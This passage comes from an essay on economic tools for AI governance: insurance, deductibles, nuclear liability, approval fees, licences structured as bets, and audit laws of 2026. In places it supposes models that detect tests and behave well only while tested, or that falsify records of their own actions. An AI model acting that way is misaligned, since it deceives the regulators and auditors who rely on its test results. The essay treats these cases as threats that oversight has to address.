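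Insurers also have a legal advantage over other outsiders. In most American states, an insurer can cancel a policy retroactively if the customer misstated something important when applying. This gives a developer a reason to answer truthfully, though a weak one if it couldn't pay its victims without insurance. If the insurer cancels, the victims may get nothing.

### One premium for both developers

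Suppose the law made each of the two invented developers insure the whole $500 billion of harm. A fair premium, one that just covers the insurer's expected payments, would be $0.5 billion for the confident developer and $50 billion for the doubtful one. If the insurer could tell them apart, the confident developer would buy a policy and release its model. The doubtful one would not release its model, because the premium exceeds the $20 billion that release is worth to it. The requirement would work even on a judgment-proof developer, because the developer has to pay before the release instead of after the disaster.

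An insurer that can't tell the two types of developer apart, and thinks they are equally common, has to charge both about $25 billion. Neither will pay that, so neither releases its model. The insurer has the same hidden information problem as the regulator, and the result is the same.

If 70% of developers are confident, the premium falls to $15.35 billion and both confident and doubtful developers buy insurance. The confident developer then pays about thirty times its fair premium. Insurance from a badly informed insurer can also do more harm than no insurance, because the doubtful developer releases a model that strict liability alone would have kept off the market, provided the developer had enough money to lose for liability to deter it.

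Cristian Trout (2024) claims in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that making insurance compulsory eliminates adverse selection. A mandate stops safe developers from releasing without insurance and leaving the insurer with only the dangerous ones. But it doesn't help the insurer identify the safe developers, and at $25 billion they would rather not release.

### Making the developer keep part of the loss

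*Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) proposes a way for insurers to learn customers' risk without inspecting them, which economists call screening. The insurer offers a choice of policies. One covers the whole loss at a high premium, while another is cheaper but leaves the customer to pay part of any loss, called the deductible. Customers who expect an accident prefer full cover and the rest are content with the cheaper policy, so the insurer can infer each customer's risk from the choice.

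In the two-developer example, let *D* be the deductible in billions of dollars. An insurer that wants only confident customers charges them a fair premium on the rest of the loss, 0.001 × (500 − *D*). If the doubtful developer bought the same policy, it would pay that premium and also expect to pay 0.1 × *D* in deductibles. It stays away only if

0.001 × (500 − *D*) + 0.1 × *D* > 20

which requires a deductible of about $197 billion.

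| Deductible | Premium | Doubtful developer's expected total cost | What it would keep from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $19.5 billion |
| $50 billion | $0.45 billion | $5.45 billion | $14.55 billion |
| $100 billion | $0.4 billion | $10.4 billion | $9.6 billion |
| $150 billion | $0.35 billion | $15.35 billion | $4.65 billion |
| $197 billion | $0.3 billion | $20 billion | nothing |

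The confident developer expects to pay $0.5 billion in total whatever the deductible. The insurer could also offer the doubtful developer full cover for $50 billion, but that developer would refuse. So if the cheap policy has a deductible slightly above $197 billion, only a confident developer would buy it.

The deductible is almost as large as the warranty or bond that would deter the doubtful developer, because all three work by exposing the developer to a loss of about $200 billion. Insurance adds about $303 billion of cover for victims, but the developer reveals its belief through the part of the loss it leaves uninsured.

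A deductible also works only if the developer can pay it. Mowshowitz calculated from Anthropic's registration statement that the company had $131 billion on hand before its share sale and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing. If the doubtful developer could lose only $131 billion, the policy would cost it an expected $13.4 billion, and it would release its model. The share sale raised $81 billion, which would bring the total to $212 billion if Anthropic received all of it, but the terms it filed allowed existing shareholders to sell some of the shares and keep the proceeds. An insurer could demand the deductible in advance, but this would amount to an assurance bond, with the same holding costs.

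Even a confident developer might not want to risk $197 billion, because one unlucky incident could ruin it. Suppose the risk adds $5 billion to its borrowing costs. It would then prefer full cover at a single premium for everyone if more than about 90% of developers were confident. But that arrangement wouldn't last, because a rival insurer could draw away the confident developers by offering slightly less cover for much less money, leaving the original insurer with the doubtful ones. Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that in such cases a competitive market may have no stable set of policies.

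### What inspection adds

An insurer that inspects developers has less need for deductibles. Suppose its inspectors catch 70% of doubtful models, as the evaluators did in the earlier example. About 77% of the developers that pass are then confident ones, and the fair premium after a clean inspection is $11.9 billion. Confident developers would pay that premium, but so would the 30% of doubtful developers that the inspectors miss.

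A regulator that received the same inspection reports would reach the same estimate without an insurer. The insurer's advantage is its financial motive to investigate thoroughly, and that motive depends on the size of the policy. On a $50 million policy, the two developers' expected claims differ by $4.95 million, so no sensible insurer would spend more than that to find out which one it was covering. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its own records, a rate that would use up the insurer's whole budget in less than ten days.

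Competition between insurers causes another problem, because a developer can apply to several of them. If five insurers independently inspect a faulty model, and each has a 30% chance of missing the fault, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The developer will buy from an insurer that missed it, since that insurer will offer the lowest price. Economists call this the winner's curse: the insurer that gets the business tends to be one that underestimated the risk. Trout notes that insurers charge extra when a risk is uncertain, probably to protect themselves from this. The regulator could also require insurers to share their refusals, as long as one careless inspector's refusal can't block a sound model everywhere.

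### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Insurance, like a catastrophe bond, can make a developer less careful, so it might make the world more dangerous even when the insurer is well informed. Legal scholars have argued for years about whether insurers offset this effect by supervising their customers.

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue compared insurers to regulators, because both set standards of conduct and check whether people follow them. Supporters can point to insurers that have audited their customers, enforced safety codes, paid for research into safer technology and even lobbied for stricter laws. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz were more doubtful in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). Sceptics can point to insurers that charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid being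 sued.

Insurers have good reasons to do less than they could. If one insurer pays for safety research, its competitors benefit without contributing. If it gives a customer good advice, the customer can follow it and then buy a cheaper policy elsewhere. A demanding insurer also risks losing customers to one that asks fewer questions.

Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff applied these doubts to AI in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), using the record of cyber insurance. Their earlier paper with Daniel Woods, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), found that after a cyberattack, companies often let lawyers run the investigation to keep its findings confidential in court. The lawyers sometimes told the investigators not to write a report. Insurers therefore had trouble learning which precautions had failed, even when they were paying for the investigation.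 An AI developer would probably get the same legal advice after an incident, and its insurer would lose the evidence it needed to price the next policy.

Cyber insurers have had some success too. After ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, many insurers started refusing to cover companies that let staff log in with only a password. This probably did some good, and an insurer can easily check whether a company meets the requirement. Alignment has no comparable precaution that an insurer could require.

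Trout (2025) tries to settle the dispute with a more general framework in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* He admits that both sides, himself included, had mostly collected examples. He first asks what makes an industry careless, because an insurer can improve matters only if something is already wrong. The causes might include companies that can't pay for the harm they do, competition for market share, hopes of a government rescue, or overconfidence. He then asks whether the insurer is able and willing to correct them.

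By this reasoning, insurance is most useful against catastrophes that harm outsiders, because they can't punish a company by taking their business elsewhere, as injured customers already do. Trout finds most of the causes of carelessness among the leading AI developers. Trout adds that a serious accident at one company would damage the reputation of them all, so each bears only part of the harm from its own accidents.

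He doesn't expect the insurance market to correct this on its own. He recommends a law that would require only a few major developers to buy insurance, and only against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally they would all buy it from one specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. He thinks a broad mandate covering routine risks would be worse. He would also prohibit pure captives, which are insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself. OpenAI has considered setting one up, according to a 2025 *Financial Times* report summarised in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Plan To Use Investor Funds To Settle Multibillion-Dollar Lawsuits*. A regulator could learn little from a captive's premium, because the developer would in effect set it.

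A single insurer would prevent developers from shopping around for a careless inspector and would keep the benefits of its own safety research. A mutual would also have a strong motive to inspect. If the two invented developers formed one and shared losses equally, each would expect to pay $25.25 billion, so the confident developer could save nearly $25 billion by exposing the other. But it would have the same motive to accuse a rival with a sound model. Members would be reluctant to open their training records to an organisation run by their competitors, so the inspectors would have to be independent of the members and bound to secrecy.

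Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business that might benefit from a mandate. He says the company did not fund the research. His conclusion also assumes that insurers can judge a developer's risk, which is the main point in dispute.

### How the United States insures nuclear power

Trout's model is the American nuclear industry. When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, private insurers together could offer only $60 million of cover for each plant. A government study that year estimated that the worst accident might cause $7 billion of property damage. Congress therefore promised up to $500 million of public money on top of the insurance and capped total liability at the sum of the two. Operators have since replaced most of the public money with their own, in two layers.

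| Layer | Who pays | Approximate limit |
|---|---|---|
| First | A pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers | $500 million per site |
| Second | Every reactor operator, after an accident | $166 million per reactor, or $16 billion in all |
| Beyond both | Whoever Congress decides should pay | No fixed amount |

Liability is exclusive, so in practice the operator's insurance pays whether the fault lay with the operator, the reactor's designer or a valve supplier, and victims don't have to work out which of them to sue. After a large release of radiation, the operator must also give up most of its usual legal defences.

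Trout would similarly make AI developers exclusively and strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. A victim wouldn't need to prove whether the developer or its business customer made the mistake, but would still have to find out whose model was involved, which took some time after the Hugging Face attack. Customers would have less reason to be careful with the models they use. Trout accepts this because he thinks developers are better placed to prevent such accidents.

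Operators pay for the second layer through retrospective premiums, which fall due only if an accident costs more than the first layer covers. No operator pays more than about $25 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the whole amount could take nearly seven years. Unlike a bond, this arrangement leaves the money in the business until it is needed. But each reactor's share is the same however safe it is, so regulators can't use the premium to tell which plants are dangerous. The arrangement would also be hard to copy for AI because there are so few developers. Raising $500 billion from six of them would take about $83 billion each, while the nuclear scheme takes $166 million from each of roughly 95 reactors.

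Inspections are the more relevant part of the nuclear precedent. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on insuring operators' liability to the public, regularly sends specialised engineers into the plants and gives the operators its reports and recommendations. Operators also own a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, whose members must belong to the inspection institute that the industry founded after Three Mile Island. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took the unusual step of sharing them with the company's board and the federal nuclear regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

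That episode is good evidence that private inspectors can find a serious problem and force a company to act, but weaker evidence that they can replace a regulator, because part of the institute's power came from its ability to alert one. Nuclear inspectors also have the advantage of working on plants whose designs government engineers have already approved, and they can examine a pump or watch a control room. An insurer of AI models would have to judge how a model behaves when nobody is watching, with no record of past disasters to learn from.

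American insurers have never had to pay for an accident on the scale described in the 1957 study. They paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for Three Mile Island. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the total cost of the Fukushima disaster at ¥21.5 trillion, then about $190 billion, more than ten times what the American scheme could raise.

Trout defends a cap on liability because nobody could afford the insurance premium without one. He would set the cap well above what a developer could pay from its own assets. He doubts that raising it far beyond about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would mainly reduce their activity.

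In the example, a cap slightly above $200 billion would be ideal if the insurer could tell the two developers apart. The doubtful developer would face a fair premium of just over $20 billion and would not release, while the confident one would pay about $0.2 billion and release. If the insurer couldn't tell them apart, it would charge both about $10 billion, and both would release. Raising the cap above about $396 billion would push the shared premium past $20 billion, and neither would release. So no cap would stop only the doubtful developer unless the insurer could already tell the two apart.

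### What developers could buy in 2026

In late 2026 insurers offered very little of the cover these schemes would need. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models had a limit of $50 million, a spokesman said in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. That is 0.01% of the harm in the example. Asianet Newsable noted a 2025 *Financial Times* report, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the largest developers were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover but that this much cover does not exist.

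Anthropic similarly warned investors in its registration statement, quoted by the National Law Review, that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough money or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It described the market for AI insurance as "nascent and evolving" and said some cover might be unavailable at a reasonable price, or at all. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reported that the company's insurance had already failed to cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that it had given some indemnities (promises to cover other parties' losses) with no upper limit.

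A regulator can't infer from these warnings whether Anthropic's models are aligned. Insurers would probably have too little money to cover any leading developer, whether they were confident or doubtful about its models' alignment. If insurers later offered large policies to some developers and refused others, a refusal would be much more informative.

Insurers are especially worried about many claims arriving at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 business customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year and has less than a 1-in-500 chance of paying more than $200 million in any year. If all the customers use the same AI model and a single fault would hit them together, its expected payout is the same, but it has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion. According to aicentral, Kevin Kalinich of the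 insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a failure that spread through a widely used model.

Many insurers have been preparing to leave AI out of their ordinary policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI in July 2025. According to Carrier Management (2026), the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and certain other injuries, including harm from advertising, that arise out of generative AI. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported 4,078 records of such exclusions in state filings up to 31 July 2026, 2,369 of them already in force.

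The count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors and so gains if they worry about gaps in their cover. The company counts records state by state, so one insurer's exclusion may appear many times. Bloomberg Law also reports 2,369 but describes it as the number filed for general liability policies, whereas Rosanes's total includes several other kinds of policy. Insurers also don't necessarily use the exclusions they file. AIG told regulators that it had no immediate plans to apply the ones it had requested.

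These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, though developers may feel them indirectly. A business whose own insurer won't pay has more reason to demand that the developer cover its losses. Insurance brokers, who negotiate for these businesses, have objected. In October 2026 Nick Studer, head of insurance broking at Marsh, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and lead to more disputes. Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer insisted on an exclusion. Marsh has a commercial interest in keeping cover available, but it is probably right about the disputes, because a claim may involve AI only slightly. If a contractor used AI for a single cost estimate, a later claim about the building could be excluded.

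A blanket exclusion is also useless to a regulator as evidence, since it treats the best and worst models alike. Policies written specifically for AI ought to be more informative, because insurers often test a system before covering it, which Hindustan Times describes as a de facto audit. But Bloomberg Law found that some of these policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and that others exclude systems whose workings the customer can't explain. That second exclusion could rule out most advanced models, because even their developers only partly understand them. aicentral reports that another insurer, QBE, will cover fines under the EU's AI Act only for companies that can show they comply with it. In that case the insurer relies on the regulator's standards and offers no independent judgement.

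Insurance for executives could also affect what developers write down. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that an insurer might sometimes refuse to cover a company's directors if staff had reported a safety problem internally under the White House accord. He saw this as a way to give the voluntary accord some force. It would give directors a reason to fix the problems staff reported, but also a reason to prefer that staff not report them.

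### Should the government cover the rest?

Some people in the industry have called for a federal backstop, under which the government would pay for losses too large for insurers. The United States has had one for terrorism since 2002, because many insurers stopped covering it after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government charges insurers nothing in advance and promises to pay 80% of their losses from a large attack, after each insurer has paid a deductible, up to a total of $100 billion.

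A free government backstop makes more sense for terrorism than for AI. The owner of an office tower has little influence over whether terrorists attack it, but an AI developer can make an incident much less likely by holding back a doubtful model. Suppose the government agreed to pay for all harm above $50 billion. A developer with a doubtful model could insure the first $50 billion for a fair premium of $5 billion, release the model and expect to keep $15 billion, while taxpayers took on an expected loss of $45 billion.

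Trout would have the government insure only the risks that private insurers can't cover at all. The government could charge for this, but a fair price for covering the $450 billion above the private layer would be $0.45 billion for the confident developer and $45 billion for the doubtful one. If it charged both the average, about $22.7 billion, neither would release its model. To charge each developer the right price, the government would have to know how likely that developer's model was to cause a disaster.

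## Can approval rules make developers with doubtful models stay away?

A regulator that can't tell which developer has the dangerous model can still make that developer unwilling to apply for approval. It can charge every applicant a nonrefundable fee, then have outside testers examine the model, and approve only models that pass. This is screening, as in the insurer's choice of policies, except that a developer reveals its belief about its model by applying or staying away.

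In the two-developer example, suppose the test passes 95% of good models and 5% of bad ones. Applying is then worth $19 billion to the confident developer (95% of $20 billion) and $1 billion to the doubtful one, so any fee between those amounts attracts the first and deters the second. If bad models pass half the time, perhaps because they detect the test and behave well during it, applying is worth $10 billion to the doubtful developer, and the fee must exceed $10 billion to deter it.

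| Bad models that pass | Fee needed to deter the doubtful developer | Society's average gain with no fee | Society's average gain with that fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | over $1 billion | $8.5 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 20% | over $4 billion | $6.3 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 50% | over $10 billion | $1.8 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 80% | over $16 billion | nothing, because the regulator refuses everyone | $9.3 billion |

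The table assumes that the two kinds of developer are equally common. The government receives the fee, so society as a whole doesn't lose it. A fee adds little if the test is already good, but it helps a lot if the test is weak. In principle, a weak test with a high fee works as well as an excellent test.

To set the right fee, though, the regulator has to know how often bad models pass the test. If it charges $1.5 billion because it thinks they pass 5% of the time, but they actually pass half the time, both developers will apply and the regulator will trust every pass. If it doesn't know which rate is right, it could charge just over $10 billion, which deters the doubtful developer in either case and leaves the confident one an expected $9 billion. But that fee would also deter a small company with a sound model if release were worth only $5 billion to it, so the fee would have to depend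 on what release was worth to each applicant.

Refunding the fee to developers that pass would make it equivalent to the earlier bond, which a developer loses if its model fails the test. This would cost the confident developer much less. If half of bad models pass, deterring the doubtful developer takes a deposit of just over $20 billion. The confident developer would lose that deposit only 5% of the time, at an average cost of $1 billion instead of $10 billion.

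A developer could also apply again after failing. This does no harm if it pays the fee each time, because repeating a gamble that loses money on average doesn't make it profitable. Private rehearsal is a bigger problem, as it was for pre-registration, because a developer can test its model privately and pay the fee only once a version passes.

The rule also works only if the regulator follows it consistently. If the fee deters developers with doubtful models, every applicant has a good model, including the 5% whose models fail. Each refusal then costs society $19.5 billion, so the regulator will be tempted to approve the failures as well. Once developers expect that, those with doubtful models will apply. The regulator must therefore refuse models that it has good reason to think are safe, which would be hard to defend to a legislature.

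### When a useless drug is worth testing

Drug companies already face a costly test of this kind. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) ask when a company that knows its drug is useless would still pay for a clinical trial. In their first example, a trial costs $10 million and leads to approval for 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, testing a useless drug loses $5 million on average, so only effective drugs enter trials. If approval is worth $1 billion, testing it gains $40 million on average. With twenty useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be useless, even though the trial's error rates are the same.

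A bad product isn't worth submitting if its chance of approval is below *C*/*R*, where *C* is the cost of applying and *R* is the profit from approval. Suppose a safety evaluation cost a developer $50 million and approval brought $20 billion in profit. The cost would deter a developer with a doubtful model only if the evaluation passed fewer than one bad model in 400.

Bates and colleagues applied the same reasoning to three simplified versions of the FDA's standards, assuming the final trials cost $50 million in total.

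| Evidence required | Chance that a placebo wins approval | Expected result if approval is worth $1 billion | If worth $10 billion | If worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in two trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| Success in one trial, at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | about zero | +$450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

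Under the usual two-trial standard, a company would expect to profit from testing a placebo only if approval could make it one of the best-selling drugs ever. Under the loosest standard, the gamble would pay off even for a drug with ordinary sales. Bates and colleagues say this standard is looser than the FDA's typical practice, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one. The results also depend on the assumed cost of trials, which is lower than some published estimates of over $250 million for final-stage trials. The lower figure seems reasonable because a company testing a drug it knew to be ineffective would run the cheapest trials it could.

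Strict standards also keep out drugs that work. Isakov and colleagues (2019) weighed that loss and recommended accepting false-approval rates between 1% and 30%, depending on the disease. Bates and colleagues object that this earlier analysis treated the supply of drugs as fixed, when a looser standard would bring in worse ones. But their own rule isn't always stricter. If the profit is only five times the cost of the trial, a regulator could approve 20% of useless drugs and still leave companies no reason to test them.

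Real applicants are seldom sure whether their product works, and they will apply even if they think the chance is small. In the first example, with approval worth $100 million, a company that gave its drug a 7% chance of working would run the trial. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, model applicants with such beliefs and check the results against public data on drug approvals. They find that the regulator's errors rise or fall steadily on either side of a critical standard of evidence, which the regulator can calculate. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) adds applicants who care about risk as well as average profit. It concludes that without further assumptions about applicants' beliefs and behaviour, the regulator can guarantee only limited control over the share of bad products among those it approves. One suggested remedy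 is to offer several contracts, so that an applicant's choice reveals more of what it believes.

### Letting the developer design the test

Bates and colleagues also consider approval that needn't be all or nothing. The applicant picks a licence from a menu, pays *C* and runs the trial, and the licence caps the applicant's profit according to the results. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) emphasises that the applicant accepts the cost and the rewards before producing any data.

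A menu is incentive-aligned if no licence on it would earn more than *C* on average for a bad product. Dividing the licence's earnings by *C* gives an e-value, a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the product is bad. A high e-value is therefore strong evidence that the product is good.

Their main theorem is that a menu gives the regulator the best possible worst case if and only if it is incentive-aligned. The worst case is a market in which almost every applicant has a bad product. A menu does harm in that market if it lets applicants with bad products profit, and an incentive-aligned menu keeps them all away. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know what share of applicants are good, as it did when it had to approve or refuse both invented developers together.

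An applicant with a good product can also propose its own test. If it wants to maximize its expected profit, it will choose an all-or-nothing test that passes a bad product with probability *C*/*R*. Developer-chosen tests were a problem earlier because developers prefer lax ones, but here the regulator only has to check that an applicant with a bad product couldn't expect to profit from the proposed test.

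To check whether an approval rule would deter developers with doubtful models, a regulator must know how a bad product would score. Drug trials provide this information, because some patients receive a placebo or the existing treatment. Nobody has an equivalent for misalignment. Researchers do train models to misbehave on purpose and measure how often a test catches them, but a model that became misaligned by accident might behave differently.

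### A licence as a bet

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, extend this approach to AI companies whose models the regulator can test but can't look inside. A company pays an entry fee and chooses a licence that caps its earnings according to how its model performs, so it is in effect betting the fee on its own model.

Suppose a rule requires models to record their own actions honestly more than 90% of the time, and the provider pays a $1 billion fee. Its stake starts at the same amount. Every honest record multiplies the stake by 1.1 and every false one by 0.1, and the provider may earn the final amount, up to $20 billion. If the model is honest exactly 90% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so the provider can't expect more than its fee back, however long the test continues. If the model is honest 99% of the time, the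 average multiplier is 1.09. A run of 32 honest records reaches the cap. The 99% model has about a 72% chance of starting with such a run, compared with about 3% for the 90% model.

A menu of licences has to meet two requirements. The first, obedience, is that no provider that breaks the rule expects any licence to return more than its fee. The second, feasibility, is that every provider that complies expects at least one licence to return more than its fee. If both hold and providers act on expected profit, all compliant providers enter and all non-compliant ones stay away.

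Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu exists if and only if the non-compliant evidence distributions form a closed convex set. A provider's evidence distribution gives the probability of each possible test result for its model. The set is convex if every mixture of two non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant. It is closed if it includes its boundary, so a provider exactly on the limit, like the model above that was honest 90% of the time, counts as non-compliant.

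A licence's expected value for a mixture of providers is the weighted average of its expected values for the parts, so if neither of two non-compliant providers can expect more than the fee, a mixture of them can't either. A rule that counts the mixture as compliant therefore can't satisfy both requirements. Conversely, if the non-compliant providers form a closed convex set, a flat surface can always separate them from a compliant provider, and that surface can be turned into a licence that is worth more than the fee to the compliant provider and to none of the others.

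### Why a checklist breaks the rule

Under a hypothetical checklist, a model passes if it falsifies its records in fewer than 10% of coding tasks and fewer than 10% of research tasks. Model A falsifies its records in 16% of coding tasks and no research tasks, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. But if a provider offers a system that assigns each task to A or B at random, the system falsifies records in 8% of each kind of task and passes, though neither model has improved.

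If the regulator designs its licences so that neither A nor B can expect to recover a $1 billion fee, the random mixture can't expect to recover it either. The same is true of an honest competitor with a single model that falsifies 8% of each, because its distribution is identical to the mixture's. This competitor therefore has no reason to enter, even though it complies with both items.

Most checklists have this fault. The models that fail a given item may form a convex set, but a model fails the checklist if it fails any item, so the non-compliant set is the union of those sets. A mixture of models that fail different items can lie outside that union.

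The regulator could count every mixture of non-compliant models as non-compliant. Here, that means requiring the two rates to average less than 5%. This rule keeps out A, B and the mixture, but also the honest competitor. Raising the limit to an average of 10% would let the competitor in, along with A and B. Singh and colleagues similarly suggest replacing a minimum accuracy for the worst-served group of users with a weighted average over all groups. Mixtures of non-compliant models would then stay non-compliant, but a model could pass with poor results for one group if it did well for the others.

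The theorem is less discouraging if a licence can depend on many independent answers. Over thousands of tasks, the regulator could tell a record of 8% and 8% from one of 16% and 0%, and so admit the honest competitor while keeping out A and B. It would still have to admit the mixture, which produces the same record as the honest competitor. That may not matter if the harm depends on how many records a provider's models falsify in total, but it matters more if the regulator fears what the worse of two models would do given a good opportunity, as is usually the case with alignment.

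### What the experiments tested

Singh and colleagues ran three sets of experiments, none of which involved a language model or a test of alignment.

The first was a simulation with three forbidden distributions over three possible results. A provider mixed the distributions equally. A regulator that compared the mixture with each forbidden distribution separately granted a licence, while one that also treated mixtures as forbidden didn't. This illustrates the theorem, but a different outcome was unlikely.

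The second used real image classifiers that sorted photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a classifier could learn to rely on the background instead of the bird. The fee was 15 units and the cap was 250. After calibration on 300 images, a classifier trained to avoid this shortcut reached the cap, while an ordinary one never earned back its fee. The difference came mostly from hard cases, such as waterbirds on land.

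In the third, the simulated providers had models that treated two groups of people differently. The rule allowed a gap of up to 0.6 between the groups' rates of favourable predictions, but providers began to participate only once the gap fell to about 0.45. The licence, which used an imperfect measure of the gap, kept non-compliant providers out but also discouraged some compliant ones.

In all of these experiments, each "provider" was a program that Singh and colleagues assumed would enter whenever it expected a profit. No company made any decisions, and no classifier detected that it was being tested, so the experiments can't show whether licences would keep out a model that behaves well only when tested.

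### Auditors in Gujarat

These calculations all assume that whoever runs the test reports the result honestly. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested that assumption on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

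The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules, which assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a common fund. Technical staff remeasured pollution at some plants to check the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% actually did. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems were also more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst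 polluters.

This is strong evidence because the researchers assigned plants at random and measured emissions independently. It can't show exactly how much each change contributed, since random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat measurements all began together. An AI regulator would have trouble copying the repeat measurements, because two competent teams may disagree about whether a model is aligned, whereas an engineer can return to a chimney with the same instrument.

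The Gujarat figures imply that the old auditors passed at least 88% of the plants that broke the particle limit. If AI testers passed bad models at that rate, the fee needed to deter the doubtful developer would be about $17.6 billion. If false passes fell by 80%, the fee would drop to about $3.5 billion. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that changing who hires the tester could matter as much as designing a better test.

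### Who hires the verifier in 2026?

American lawmakers and companies adopted four arrangements for outside checks on AI in the second half of 2026.

| Arrangement | Who picks the verifier? | Who pays? | Who can remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Presumably the developer, by hiring another |
| California, SB 813 | The developer, if it wants one, from organisations the state has designated | The developer may | The developer can hire another, and the state can end a designation |
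| California, AB 1405 | The audited company, from registered auditors | The audited company may | The company can hire another, and the state can strike an auditor off the register |
| White House accord | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer |

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. This law is separate from the Illinois bill that would shield developers from lawsuits. The audit requirement applies to developers with revenue above $500 million and starts on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A leaflet from the technology supplier Carahsoft adds that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and that a summary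 and a redacted report must be published within 30 days.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a move from self-reporting to verification. But the audit mainly checks whether the developer has followed its own published safety framework, and a developer with a misaligned model could fully comply with a modest framework. The maximum fines are the same as New York's, so skipping the audit would be cheap for a large developer.

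California's SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme. By 2028 a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending those that misrepresent their findings or have conflicts of interest. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets a verifier accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That condition helps against outright bribery, but a verifier that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed. Verifiers must report to the state each year on their methods and funding, but the law doesn't require them to submit their findings on particular models.

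From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells audits of AI systems' compliance with California law to register first. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbids auditors to assess their own work or to seek a job with the audited company during the audit. An earlier version would also have banned them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. Each report must list what the auditor couldn't examine. That list would be valuable to a regulator, but the auditor doesn't have to give the report to anyone except the company.

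Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, so a company that disliked its auditor could probably switch auditors or leave the accord.

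Unlike the Gujarat experiment, none of the three state laws assigns auditors at random or pays them from a common fund. Neither California law requires an audit before release. A developer with a doubtful model can therefore skip the test and release the model anyway, but screening works only if skipping the test means giving up the $20 billion.

### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

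If the law doesn't require certification, developers need another reason to seek it. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed offering them immunity from some lawsuits. The government would license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. The immunity would cover harm caused by other people's misuse of a certified developer's models. A developer would lose it by acting recklessly or deceitfully, and the government could withdraw a negligent certifier's licence.

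Ball argues that private bodies can revise technical standards faster than legislatures can, and that courts would otherwise set the rules slowly and unpredictably, one accident at a time. A careful company may reasonably fear paying for a crime it couldn't have foreseen. The offer might also persuade developers to open their files to a certifier when no law requires it.

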